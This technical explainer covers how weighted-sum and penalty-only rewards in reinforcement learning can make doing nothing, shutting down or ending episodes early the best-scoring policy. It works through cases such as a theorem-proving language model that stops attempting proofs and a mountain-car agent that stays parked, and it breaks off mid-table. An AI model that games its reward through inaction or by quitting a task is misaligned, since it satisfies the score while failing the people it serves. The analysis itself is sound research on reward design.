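# Why weighted-sum rewards can make doing nothing the best policy

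## Weighted-sum rewards and the policy that does nothing

A weighted-sum reward, or linear scalarisation, combines several objectives into a single score for the behaviour of an automated system. The designer multiplies each objective by a weight that represents its importance, then adds up the results. Researchers use these rewards to train controllers for dams, lifts and power grids. The designer usually chooses the weights before training starts and does not change them afterwards.

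Many of the objectives in a weighted-sum reward are things to avoid, such as cost, risk or unequal treatment. If the reward consists entirely of penalties for these, a switched-off machine gets the best possible score, because it spends nothing, endangers nobody and treats everyone alike. A good optimiser will therefore find the policy of doing nothing.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) produced this result by training a language model to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof. They compared five ways of scoring the model's attempts. One of the five only deducted points when the checker rejected a step, and gave no credit for progress or for a finished proof. Under that rule, the model's success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. The three scoring rules without any penalty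 kept success well above zero in every run. Li and Shi call the collapse an "inaction trap".

Three runs per rule is few, and the authors claim only the pattern of which rules survived, since the exact success rates were noisy. One of them also works for a company that sells AI agents, and the paper states that a coding agent carried out the experiments and the writing under the authors' direction. The logic of the penalty-only case hardly needs an experiment, though. The more useful finding is that penalties do not bring inaction merely by being there. In a second test, on tasks at a computer's command line, Li and Shi combined a penalty for harmful commands with a reward for finishing the task. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about four to about thirteen. (The small model they used rarely finished the task under either scoring rule.)

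### Policies, returns and weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by acting and receiving scores. Suppose the agent operates the gates of a dam. Each day it observes a state, such as the water level and the time of year. It then takes an action, releasing some amount of water, and receives a reward, a numerical score for that day. A policy specifies which action to take in every state the agent might meet, or the probability of taking each one.

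The return is the total of the rewards over time. For tasks with no natural end, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) uses a standard discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on, which keeps the total finite. Because rain is random, the same policy can earn different returns in different years, so training is meant to raise the expected return, the average over everything that might happen.

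With several objectives, each day brings a list of rewards instead of one. Adding up each entry separately gives the policy's return vector, the list of its expected totals:

J(π) = (J_1(π), J_2(π), …, J_n(π))

Here π stands for the policy and J_i(π) for its expected total on objective i. The weighted sum turns this list into one number:

J_w(π) = Σ w_i J_i(π)

Roijers and colleagues require the weights w_i to be positive and to sum to 1. The second requirement is only a convention, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number rescales all the scores without changing the ranking of policies.

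The weighted sum is popular in large part because it is easy to optimize. Weighting each day's rewards and then totalling them gives the same answer as totalling first and weighting afterwards, so a designer can apply the weights day by day and use any standard algorithm for a single reward. But the combined score hides the separate rewards in the vector. A policy that does a great deal of good and an equal amount of damage can score zero, the same as a policy that does nothing.

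We can compare some policies without choosing weights. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. When all the weights are positive, a dominated policy can never have the highest weighted sum, because the policy that dominates it always has a higher one.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. There are usually many such policies, each a different compromise, and the weights determine which one is chosen. But a Pareto-optimal policy can still be useless. A policy that does nothing and incurs no penalties is Pareto-optimal unless some active policy does useful work without incurring any penalties either.

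### How designers build such a reward

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the usual procedure with a water reservoir that feeds a hydroelectric plant. The designer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced at each time step, and a negative reward for each time step when farmers need more irrigation water than they get. The power reward is a service term, a part of the reward that rises when the system does its job. The flood and irrigation parts are penalty terms, which are at best zero and fall when something unwanted happens and someone records it.

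Invented figures for one year show how the sum works. Power and irrigation each have a weight of 1, and the last two columns give the total score under two weights for floods.

| Policy | Energy | Floods | Days short of water | Score, flood weight 50 | Score, flood weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to match demand | 100 | −1 | −30 | 20 | −30 |
| Keep the lake low | 70 | 0 | −60 | 10 | 10 |
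| Keep the gates shut | 0 | −3 | −365 | −515 | −665 |

The first two policies are both Pareto-optimal among the three, and both dominate the shut-gates policy. Which of the two scores higher depends on the flood weight. A designer who trains with a weight of 50 and finds the resulting flood unacceptable will raise the weight and train again. Hayes and colleagues describe this loop, in which the designer sets the numbers in the reward, trains, checks the policy, and re-engineers the reward until the behaviour is acceptable.

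They reasonably call the loop a "semi-blind manual process". Doubling the reward for power may not double the power, because the link between weights and outcomes need not be linear. They tested this on a simulated dam with one objective for flooding and one for unmet demand, drawing 30 sets of weights at random from the full range and training a separate policy for each. Most of the policies ended up with nearly the same returns, around −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for demand. An algorithm that searched directly for varied compromises found a wider spread in a single training run. This is one small simulation, and a different learning algorithm might have responded more to the weights. Still, a designer may change a weight considerably and see little change in the outcome.

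The loop also stops at the first policy that looks good enough. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a wet clutch, a part that must engage quickly and smoothly. Engineers first trained a controller on one combined reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the two objectives and found better controllers.

### Three ways of doing nothing

The do-nothing policy always takes the null action or switches the system off. Several different events can count as doing nothing, and their rewards can be very different.

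A null action leaves things alone for one time step while the environment keeps changing. For a dam, it might be a request to release no water, though some water may still flow out. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated control problems, includes a model of the dam on Lake Como in northern Italy. The simulator adjusts every request to fit physical and legal limits. While the lake is within its normal range, a request for zero still releases the required minimum. Once the lake rises above its maximum level, the height of the water determines the outflow, whatever the agent requests.

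Switching off a managed system goes further than taking a null action, because it can remove what the penalty terms measure. A clinic that closes has no waiting list and no complaints, whereas a null action leaves patients in the queue, where they can still incur a penalty for waiting.

An agent can also avoid penalties by ending the episode, which is one complete run of a task from a starting state to a stopping point. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* treats every episode as ending in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which always gives a reward of zero, so there are no penalties after the episode ends. This does no harm in a task such as reaching the top of a hill quickly, where each step carries a penalty and the summit is the only exit, because the agent learns to climb fast. But if there is another exit, such as a crash or a quit command, the agent may get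 the highest total reward by taking it at once.

In the reservoir example, keeping the gates shut for a year scores −515 or worse, far below the 0 that a controller would score if it could end the simulation before the first day. Under the heavier flood weight, ending the simulation this way beats releasing water to match demand, but it still loses to keeping the lake low.

### What the reward records about inaction

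Doing nothing avoids penalties only if the reward doesn't penalize the harm caused by inaction, whether or not the reward has any positive terms. The Lake Como reward in *Gym4ReaL* consists of five penalties: for unmet demand, overflow, a lake that falls too low, releases beyond what users need, and requests outside the permitted range. An agent that requests zero every day still scores badly, because the term for unmet demand subtracts each day's full demand.

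*Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a simpler dam, for which the cost of idleness is easy to work out. Let s be the water in storage and a the day's release. The flooding threshold is 300 units and the daily demand is 10, and the reward is

−0.5 × max(0, s − 300) − 0.5 × max(0, 10 − a)²

before a final rescaling. A release of 10 meets the demand and makes the second term zero. A release of zero costs 0.5 × 10², or 50 units, every day, and a flood penalty joins it if the storage climbs past 300. Delete the second term and the picture changes. Shut gates then cost nothing until the lake is full, although the farmers downstream are just as short of water as before.

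The wording of a penalty can hide this difference. A penalty on every "unproductive step" applies only when the agent acts, though a designer might add it to discourage idleness. Li and Shi warn against this penalty because the easiest way to avoid it is to take no steps. The dam's penalty for unmet demand, by contrast, applies every day, with or without a release.

A reward can also count only some of the harm. In the lift simulation of Salaorni and colleagues, the reward deducts points each second for people waiting or riding, so a parked lift steadily loses points. But people who find the queue full take the stairs, and the reward does not count them. The per-second penalty for leaving the lift parked therefore stops growing once the queue is full, however many people end up walking.

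### Two faults that look alike

A trained system may sit idle because of either of two faults. Inaction may be the highest-scoring policy, given the reward and the options open to the agent. It is then a degenerate optimum, a policy that maximises the reward as written while defeating its purpose. The other possible fault is a learning trap, in which an active policy scores higher but training failed to reach it because of how the agent learns, including what it happens to try.

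A learning trap and a degenerate optimum need different fixes. More training or a better algorithm can lead an agent out of a learning trap. With a degenerate optimum, they only make the system settle on inaction more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward or the available actions. The designer can often tell the two apart by scoring the do-nothing policy and a hand-written active policy under the same reward. If the active policy scores higher, inaction cannot be the optimum, and the fault lies in training. If it scores lower, the test is inconclusive, because a better active policy might exist that nobody has written.

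The penalty-only experiment of Li and Shi is a clear case of a degenerate optimum, because no policy can do better than zero errors. Another of their five scoring rules kept the penalty for rejected steps and added a credit for progress. Under this rule, success collapsed in two of the three runs and reached 100 per cent in the third. The reward was identical in all three runs, so it cannot explain the difference alone. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) reports a similar result. With a deduction for invalid actions, a simulated network attacker kept to safe moves that earned nothing and scored 0, compared with 359 without the deduction.

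Designers sometimes change a reward only to help training. The lift reward in *Gym4ReaL* deducts points for waiting and adds a bonus for delivering passengers to the ground floor. Salaorni and colleagues include the bonus because it speeds up learning and because the agent would otherwise never receive a positive reward. They say it is not strictly necessary to solve the task, since fewer people waiting already means a better score.

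## When doing nothing gets the highest score

A designer can often tell before training whether doing nothing will score highest. This depends on the value of each reward term when the system does nothing, and on how much penalty the system must incur to do its job.

### Rewards made only of penalties

Let C_i(π) be the expected total of penalty i under policy π, written as a positive amount, so that the matching entry in the return vector is J_i(π) = −C_i(π). Let π₀ be the do-nothing policy, and suppose that it keeps every penalty as low as any policy can:

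C_i(π₀) ≤ C_i(π) for every penalty i and every policy π

Multiply each of these inequalities by a weight w_i that is zero or more, and add them up:

Σ w_i C_i(π₀) ≤ Σ w_i C_i(π)

The left side is the total weighted penalty for doing nothing, and no policy has a smaller one. Doing nothing therefore gets the highest score as long as no weight is negative. A negative weight would be absurd here, since it would reward the system for causing harm. Another policy can tie with doing nothing only if the two are equal on every penalty that has a positive weight.

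More sophisticated ways of combining the penalties don't help either. Roijers and colleagues define a broad class of scoring rules, called monotonically increasing, under which a policy that is at least as good as another on every objective never gets a lower score. The do-nothing policy is at least as good as every other policy on every objective here, so it gets the highest score or ties for it under all of these rules. The class includes scoring a policy by its worst penalty, squaring the penalties before adding them, and counting how many penalties stay under a limit. The counting rule allows more ties, because a useful policy that stays under every limit gets the same score as doing nothing, but it still gives no reason to prefer the useful policy.

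The same goes for dynamic weighting, in which the weights change during training or operation. If an algorithm picks new weights after each round of training, the proof applies to each round separately. If the weights change during an episode or depend on how the policy behaves, the proof needs the slightly stronger assumption that inaction incurs no penalty at any step. Inaction then scores exactly zero and everything else scores zero or less, however the weights change.

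The proof fails if the reward includes even one penalty that is lower under some active policy than under inaction. If that penalty has a large enough weight, the active policy scores higher than doing nothing. The Lake Como reward includes such a penalty, for unmet demand.

### The car that stayed in the valley

In an early experiment, a trained agent ended up in this position. Nguyen (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, used a standard test problem called mountain car, in which a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the right-hand slope. It must first reverse up the left-hand slope to gain momentum. At each step the agent accelerates forwards, accelerates backwards or leaves the throttle at zero, which is the null action. Each time step, each backward acceleration and each forward acceleration carries a separate one-point penalty.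 An episode ends when the car reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

Nguyen trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, on images of the scene. Training ran for 200,000 steps with each of six sets of weights, listed here in the order time, backward acceleration, forward acceleration. Three sets gave time a weight of 0.5 or 1. The other three, (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1), gave time no weight, and with each of them the agent learned to always choose the null action.

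When time has no weight, only the penalties for acceleration remain, and a parked car incurs none. At (0, 0.5, 0.5), staying parked is the only way to get the perfect score of zero. With the other two sets of weights, other behaviours tie with staying parked. At (0, 1, 0), for example, a car that only accelerates forwards also scores zero, so the reward alone can't explain why the agent chose to coast.

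Nguyen correctly concludes that the agent may stop acting when the weight on time is too low. But the experiment included no weights between 0 and 0.5, so it does not show where this threshold is. To find it, we need to compare what the agent gains by acting with what it loses.

### The break-even weight

Suppose the reward has a service term B with weight w_0, as well as the penalties:

S(π) = w_0 B(π) − Σ w_i C_i(π)

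Suppose also that inaction provides no service and incurs no penalties, so that it scores zero. Inaction is then optimal exactly when no policy scores above zero, which means

w_0 B(π) ≤ Σ w_i C_i(π) for every policy π

A policy that provides no service meets this condition automatically. For any policy that does provide some, we can divide both sides by B(π), which leaves w_0 on its own:

w_0 ≤ Σ w_i C_i(π) / B(π)

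The right side is the weighted penalty that the policy incurs per unit of service. Inaction stays optimal as long as w_0 is no larger than the smallest of these ratios. That smallest ratio is the break-even weight:

w_0* = min Σ w_i C_i(π) / B(π), over all policies with B(π) > 0

Below w_0*, every policy that provides any service scores lower than doing nothing. At w_0*, the highest-scoring of these policies ties with doing nothing, and above w_0* it scores higher.

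Adding a penalty can raise the break-even weight but never lower it, because the penalty adds zero or more to every ratio. A designer who adds terms for cost, safety and fairness one at a time, without changing the service weight, may therefore push the break-even weight above the service weight without noticing. A penalty doesn't have this effect if some policy can do the job without incurring it and with low penalties from the other terms. This may be why the penalty for harmful commands in Li and Shi's command-line test did not make their model passive: it could work on the task using harmless commands, which were not penalized.

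The break-even weight also depends on the units. If the designer records energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the energy figures become a thousand times larger, which raises the service weight needed to break even. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, warn that an objective on a much larger scale than the others can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. A service weight that looks large may therefore be far below break-even.

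When inaction also incurs penalties, the designer can do the same calculation with differences, dividing the extra penalty that a policy incurs, compared with inaction, by the extra service it provides. In mountain car, a parked car is penalized for all 100 time steps, so a car that reaches the goal in T steps avoids 100 − T of those penalties. Suppose a successful run takes 60 steps and accelerates on every one. It avoids 40 time-step penalties but incurs 60 acceleration penalties, so it scores higher than staying parked only if the weight on a time step is more than 60/40 = 1.5 times the weight on an acceleration.

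### Two districts

A small invented example shows how one more penalty can turn a working system off. An operator provides a service in two districts, A and B, at levels x_A and x_B between 0 (off) and 1 (full). The quantities in the reward are:

- people served: 10x_A + 6x_B
- energy: 4x_A + 4x_B
- risk: x_A + 2x_B
- gap between the districts: |x_A − x_B|

Energy and risk each have a weight of 1, so full service costs 5 points in A and 6 in B. With service weight w_0 and gap weight g, the score is

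S = w_0(10x_A + 6x_B) − (5x_A + 6x_B) − g|x_A − x_B|

We only need to compare the four policies that set each district to either off or full. The score is linear in the two service levels wherever A gets at least as much service as B, and also wherever B gets at least as much as A. In each of these regions, the score therefore reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners of the two regions are those four policies.

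| Policy | People served | Energy + risk | Gap | Score: w_0 = 0.6, g = 0 | Score: w_0 = 0.6, g = 3 | Score: w_0 = 0.7, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| B only | 6 | 6 | 1 | −2.4 | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Both in full | 16 | 11 | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.2 |

With a service weight of 0.6 and no gap penalty, serving A earns 6 points and loses 5, while serving B earns 3.6 and loses 6. The best policy serves only A, for a score of 1.

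The designer sees that B gets nothing and adds a gap penalty with a weight of 3. Serving A alone now scores −2. Fully serving both districts leaves no gap but still scores −1.4, because serving B subtracts more from the score than it adds. Shutdown also leaves no gap, and it wins with a score of 0. Any gap weight above 1 would have had the same effect, because serving A alone was only 1 point ahead of shutdown.

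At g = 3, each active policy breaks even at the service weight w_0 that makes its score zero. This weight is 8/10 for serving A alone, 9/6 for serving B alone, and 11/16, or 0.6875, for serving both. Since 11/16 is the smallest of the three, the best policy serves nobody at a weight of 0.68 and everybody in full at 0.69. At higher weights, full service still outscores both one-district policies.

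Without the gap penalty, the best policy is shutdown for service weights up to 0.5, serving only A from 0.5 to 1, and serving both districts above 1. Adding the penalty makes shutdown the best policy between 0.5 and 0.6875, but between 0.6875 and 1 it makes serving both districts best, which is what the designer wanted. So whether the gap penalty helps depends on the service weight. A hard minimum on the number of people served would rule out shutdown at any weight.

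### Why the best policy changes suddenly

The jump from nobody to everybody comes from the geometry of weighted sums. A decision problem with a finite number of states and actions has a finite number of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049. We can plot each deterministic policy's return vector as a point. A policy that chooses actions at random has a return vector somewhere between those points.

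Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the return vectors of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, such as a cube or a pyramid. They describe each policy by the share of time the system spends in each state taking each action. These shares cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves. These conditions are linear and finite in number, so the shares that satisfy them form a polytope, whose corners are the deterministic policies. Each objective is a weighted sum of the shares, so the return vectors also form a polytope.

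Luo and Pappas's proof concerns long-run averages. Li and colleagues prove the same for discounted totals, provided the system has some chance of starting in every state. Luo and Pappas also assume that, under any policy, the system ends up circulating within a single set of states. An irreversible off switch violates this assumption, because under a policy that never uses the switch, the system stays on if it starts on and stays off if it starts off. But their proof that every policy amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones doesn't need the assumption, and it is enough to give a polytope.

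With two objectives, the polytope is a polygon on a graph. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. If we slide this line towards higher scores, the last part of the polygon it touches is a corner, or a whole edge if the line is parallel to that edge. If we tilt the line slightly by changing the weights, it usually still touches the same corner last. If we tilt it further, the last point of contact jumps to the next corner.

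Luo and Pappas give an example in which a sensor monitors a robot arm and decides when to transmit an update. More updates reduce the receiver's error, but each transmission incurs a penalty. When 30 per cent of transmissions get through, the same policy is optimal for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1, so a designer could raise the penalty by more than 60 per cent from the bottom of that range without changing the optimal policy. A range this wide might partly explain why so many of the dam policies trained by Hayes and colleagues had nearly the same returns, although the learning algorithm could also be responsible.

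The jumps can be small. Luo and Pappas prove that policies at neighbouring corners of their polytope of time shares differ in the action taken in exactly one state. In a problem with thousands of states, changing one action may hardly matter, and as the weights change, the policy can move through so many corners that its path looks smooth. But if the changed action is whether to switch on, one step takes the system from idle to fully active.

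### When the change is gradual

A system with continuous controls has infinitely many options, and its set of return vectors can have a curved edge. In a single district, for example, full service might reach 10 people and subtract 10 points from the score. If the deduction is 10x at service level x, the score is 10w_0x − 10x, where w_0 is the service weight. The best service level is 0 when w_0 is below 1 and jumps to 1 when w_0 exceeds 1.

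Now let the cost be 5x + 5x², so that full service still costs 10 but the first units are cheap and later ones are dearer. The score is 10w_0x − 5x − 5x². Setting its slope to zero gives 10w_0 − 5 − 10x = 0, so the best level is

x = w_0 − 0.5

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Service starts when the weight passes 0.5 and grows steadily until the weight reaches 1.5. At a weight of 1, where the straight-line version switches abruptly, the curved version provides half service. (If we drop the 5x and start the cost at zero slope, any positive service weight produces some service, and the break-even weight falls to zero.)

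Rising marginal costs are common because a pump or a power station usually serves the easiest demand first. Start-up costs have the opposite effect. If the operator must pay a fixed amount before serving anyone, low levels of service are poor value and may never be optimal.

The designer can also put the curve in the scoring rule. In the sensor example, Luo and Pappas replaced the fixed penalty per transmission with an S-shaped penalty that rises steeply around a transmission rate of 0.6. The best policy then lay on an edge of the polytope, between two corners. Under this policy, the sensor chooses its action at random in one state and follows fixed rules in all the others.

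### Compromises that no weights can select

Weighted-sum scoring can also rule out some efficient outcomes, as Nguyen showed with another test problem, deep sea treasure. An agent steers a submarine over a grid, loses one point per move and finds more valuable treasure further from the start. In the three-column version, the three efficient outcomes, written as treasure value and time, are (1, −3), (26.25, −5) and (100, −7). Nguyen reports that no positive weights lead to the middle one.

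To check this by hand, let a be the weight on treasure and b the weight on time. The middle outcome beats the nearest treasure only if 25.25 extra units of treasure outweigh two extra moves, so a/b must be above 2/25.25, or about 0.079. It beats the furthest treasure only if saving two moves outweighs losing 73.75 units of treasure, so a/b must also be below 2/73.75, or about 0.027, and no ratio can satisfy both conditions.

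Nguyen avoided this by capping the treasure value at 20 before applying the weights. The outcomes become (1, −3), (20, −5) and (20, −7), which score −1, 7.5 and 6.5 with equal weights of 0.5. The second outcome scores highest, and the trained agent settled on it. Nonlinear rules like this cap are not always better, though. In mountain car, Nguyen's thresholds did worse overall than plain weights, and choosing them required observing the range of values and then trying several sets.

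The middle outcome is unreachable, even though the polytope has no dents, because policies can be random. Suppose the submarine tosses a coin each time to choose between the nearest and the furthest treasure. On average it collects 50.5 units in five moves, nearly twice as much as the middle outcome in the same time. The middle outcome is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal once random policies are allowed, and if only averages matter, the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

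Averages are often not all that matters. The coin-tossing submarine brings back a single unit on half its trips. Roijers and colleagues point out that random choices can be unethical, for example when deciding a patient's treatment. They also describe a mine owner who can dig at one of two sites, each with a single mineral, or at a third with some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different needs. But if it has too little of either mineral, no set of prices per kilo will make it the most valuable site.

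A modest level of service may never maximize a weighted sum, even if everyone involved would accept it. As the weights change, the best policy can switch directly from shutdown to full operation.

### Whether one reward is enough

These limits are part of a wider dispute about whether a single number can represent everything a designer wants. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim, that an agent which maximises reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities we associate with intelligence.

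Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately, and had struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero developed all these skills by pursuing one goal. Silver and colleagues accept that designers may have several objectives, but say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. They prefer the single-reward problem because they regard it as the general one, whose solutions also cover the special cases.

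Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that this is backwards. A single reward is a reward vector with one entry, so methods for vectors are more general. They also argue that a weighted sum can miss good compromises, as it does in the treasure problem, and that it cannot express strict priorities, where any gain on the first objective outweighs any loss on the second. They add that an agent trained on one combined number has to relearn when the designer's priorities change, while an agent that tracks each objective separately can adapt much faster.

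Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum version of the argument, that a nonlinear rule can be turned into a single reward. Take the rule "maximise one objective, provided the other reaches a threshold". The reward must stay at zero until the episode ends, because only then is it clear whether the agent has met the threshold, and this makes learning slow. If the environment involves chance, the agent also needs to know its running totals to choose well. They admit that multi-objective methods also have drawbacks, as they usually take more computation and are less well developed.

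*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines when a reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several objectives. It proves that this is possible only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, no such reward can reproduce strict priorities, thresholds, or a rule that judges a policy by its worst objective. But if the designer only wants one particular policy to score highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, such a reward always exists.

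In the two-district example, suppose the operator wants to serve as many people as possible and considers energy use only to break ties. A large enough service weight makes full service the best policy, but it can't reproduce the operator's whole ranking of policies. The operator would use any amount of energy to serve even slightly more people, and no finite weight produces that preference for every pair of policies. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

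Skalse and Abate also show that rewards of this kind cannot express the standard forms of risk aversion, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. This result does not directly contradict Silver and colleagues, because they let the environment, and therefore the reward, depend on the entire history. A single reward that depends on history can do much more, but it gives the slow, late feedback that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe. Vamplew and his co-authors are therefore more convincing about ordinary fixed-weight rewards, while AlphaZero remains good evidence that a simple reward can produce complex skills when the goal is simple.

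### Faults in the terms and faults in the sum

If inaction minimises every penalty and there is no service term, the problem comes entirely from the choice of reward terms. Switching to a multi-objective method would not help, because no policy does better than inaction on any term. The Pareto front, the set of return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies, is then a single point, achieved only by inaction and any policies with exactly the same returns.

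When the reward includes a service term, whether doing nothing scores highest depends on the terms and on which side of the break-even weight the chosen weight falls. Because the sum is linear, the best policy switches suddenly at that weight when costs are straight lines, and some compromise policies are not selected by any weights. A multi-objective method helps here because it can show the designer several policies with their separate returns, as in the table for the two districts. A designer who sees "people served: 0" can reject that policy immediately.

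Replacing the weighted sum with another rule without examining the terms can make the problem worse. Suppose the operator of the two districts uses max-min, which picks the policy whose worst score on any objective is highest. People served counts as a positive number, and energy, risk and gap count as negative ones. Shutdown's worst score is 0. Any active policy uses energy, so its worst score is below 0, and shutdown wins however heavily the operator weights service. Under a weighted sum, an active policy can still win if it serves enough people to outweigh the penalties.

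If we instead record service as a shortfall from the 16 people the operator could serve, every weighted-sum score falls by 16w_0, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Under max-min, however, shutdown's worst entry drops to −16, compared with −8 for full service and −6 for serving A alone. The best max-min policy serves A in full and B at one-fifth of capacity, which leaves a shortfall of 4.8 people and uses 4.8 units of energy. No service weight makes that policy the only optimum of the weighted sum.

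## How cost, equity and risk penalties favour inaction

The table lists common penalties for cost, inequality and risk. For each, it gives a usual formula, the value when nothing runs, and a repair. In the formulas, x_i is the service that person or district i receives, x̄ is the average, and N is the number of people or districts.

| Penalty | Usual formula | Value at zero activity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
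| Energy or wear | Units used × price per unit | 0 | Charge for unmet demand |
| Average wait | Total wait of those served ÷ number served | 0 ÷ 0 | Count the people turned away |
| Variance | Σ (x_i − x̄)² ÷ N | 0 | Set a floor on total service |
| Service gap | Average distance between x_i and x̄ | 0 | Set a floor, or reward the lowest x_i |
| Gini coefficient | Average difference between all pairs ÷ 2x̄ | 0 ÷ 0 | Multiply equality by total output |
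| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance of the return | 0 | Set a limit on risk instead of a penalty |
| Tail loss | Average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes | 0 | Include the losses that inaction causes |

For an idle system, two of these penalties are zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the score depends on how the code handles that case. Programmers often add a tiny number to the denominator to prevent a crash. The fraction then equals zero, which means no waiting under one penalty and perfect equality under the other.

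### Cost and efficiency

A typical reward for a heating controller combines a penalty for energy with one for discomfort:

R = −w_E × energy used − w_C × degrees outside the comfortable range

Suppose that keeping a house comfortable on a winter day takes 30 units of energy, and that with the heating off the house is 8 degrees too cold on average. The warm house scores −30w_E and the cold house −8w_C, so leaving the heating off scores higher if w_E is more than 8/30 (about 0.27) times w_C. Designers may also sensibly count discomfort only when somebody is at home, but if the occupancy sensor breaks and always shows an empty house, the discomfort term disappears and the best policy is to leave the heating off.

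There is little real evidence of this failure. There seems to be no well-documented case, with weights and results, of a cost penalty leading a trained controller to switch off in heating, traffic signals, power grids or communication networks, possibly because designers in these fields already know to penalise discomfort, queues or blackouts. Nguyen's parked car is still the clearest example in a trained agent, and mountain car is a toy problem.

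Penalising average waiting time can also favour inaction, but this is less obvious because the average sounds like a measure of service. If ten patients arrive at a clinic at opening time and each consultation takes five minutes, the first patient waits 0 minutes, the second 5, and the last 45. If the clinic sees everyone, the average wait is 22.5 minutes. If it sees only the first patient and sends the rest home, the average wait is zero, because the nine patients sent home aren't counted.

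The fix is to penalise unmet demand. Suppose the clinic's score is now minus the total minutes waited, minus 20 for each patient it turns away. Seeing nobody scores −200 and seeing all ten patients scores −225. The best policy is to see the first four patients, who wait 30 minutes in total, and turn away the other six, for a score of −150. (Seeing a fifth patient gives the same score, because that patient waits exactly 20 minutes.) The clinic no longer gains by closing, but it sees all ten patients only if the penalty is above 45, because the last patient waits 45 minutes.

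A penalty for unmet demand must still be large enough to make serving people score higher than doing nothing. Measuring service as a shortfall from a fixed demand lowers every policy's score by the same amount, as in the two-district example, so the penalty has the same break-even weight as an ordinary service term. However, the penalty is easier to set because the designer can compare how bad it is to turn one person away with the cost of serving them.

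Squaring the shortfall makes the first units of release improve the reward more than the last. In the simple dam example described earlier, demand is 10 units a day and the reward subtracts half the square of the unmet demand. The first unit of release improves this term by 9.5 points, from −50 to −40.5, while the tenth improves it by only 0.5. If each unit of release also lost 3 points, the best release would be 7 units. If the shortfall penalty were instead a fixed number of points per unit, the best release would be 0 units when that number was below 3 and 10 units when it was above 3. A squared shortfall therefore makes total shutdown unlikely, but some demand usually goes unmet.

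Both versions fail if the system can reduce demand. The lift simulation by Salaorni and colleagues stops counting people who give up and take the stairs, and a clinic with a bad reputation will get fewer requests. The designer should therefore base the demand figure on an estimate of need that the system cannot influence, such as the district's population or the number of requests before the system started.

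*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) directly penalises unmet need. The paper describes a program trained to decide which intensive-care patients should get a ventilator during a shortage. The reward adds 1 point for each patient who leaves hospital alive after ventilation, and subtracts 1 for each patient who dies after ventilation or who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one. It also subtracts a small amount for each ventilator in use.

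If a patient survives with probability p when ventilated, ventilation scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, before the running cost. Refusal scores −1, so ventilation scores 2p points more. About 25 per cent of the patients in the data died, which makes the average difference about 1.5 points. For a patient who needs ten days of ventilation, the running cost would have to exceed about 0.15 points a day before refusal scored higher. Without the penalty for refusal, the difference would be only 2p − 1, and the best policy would refuse any patient with a less than even chance of survival, even if ventilators were unused.

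With about half the usual number of ventilators, the version of the trained program with a fairness penalty scored 85.4 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for a lottery, on a scale where 0 is survival with no ventilators and 100 is survival with no shortage. The program ranks the new patients and gives out the free ventilators from the top of the list until it runs out of machines or patients, so it cannot leave a ventilator idle while somebody needs it, whatever the reward. Its score therefore doesn't show that the penalty for refusal prevents inaction.

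### Equity measures when nobody gets anything

Variance, the service gap and the Gini coefficient all measure how far apart people are, but they respond differently when everybody gets less. Suppose two people receive different amounts of a service:

| Units received | Variance | Service gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
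| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

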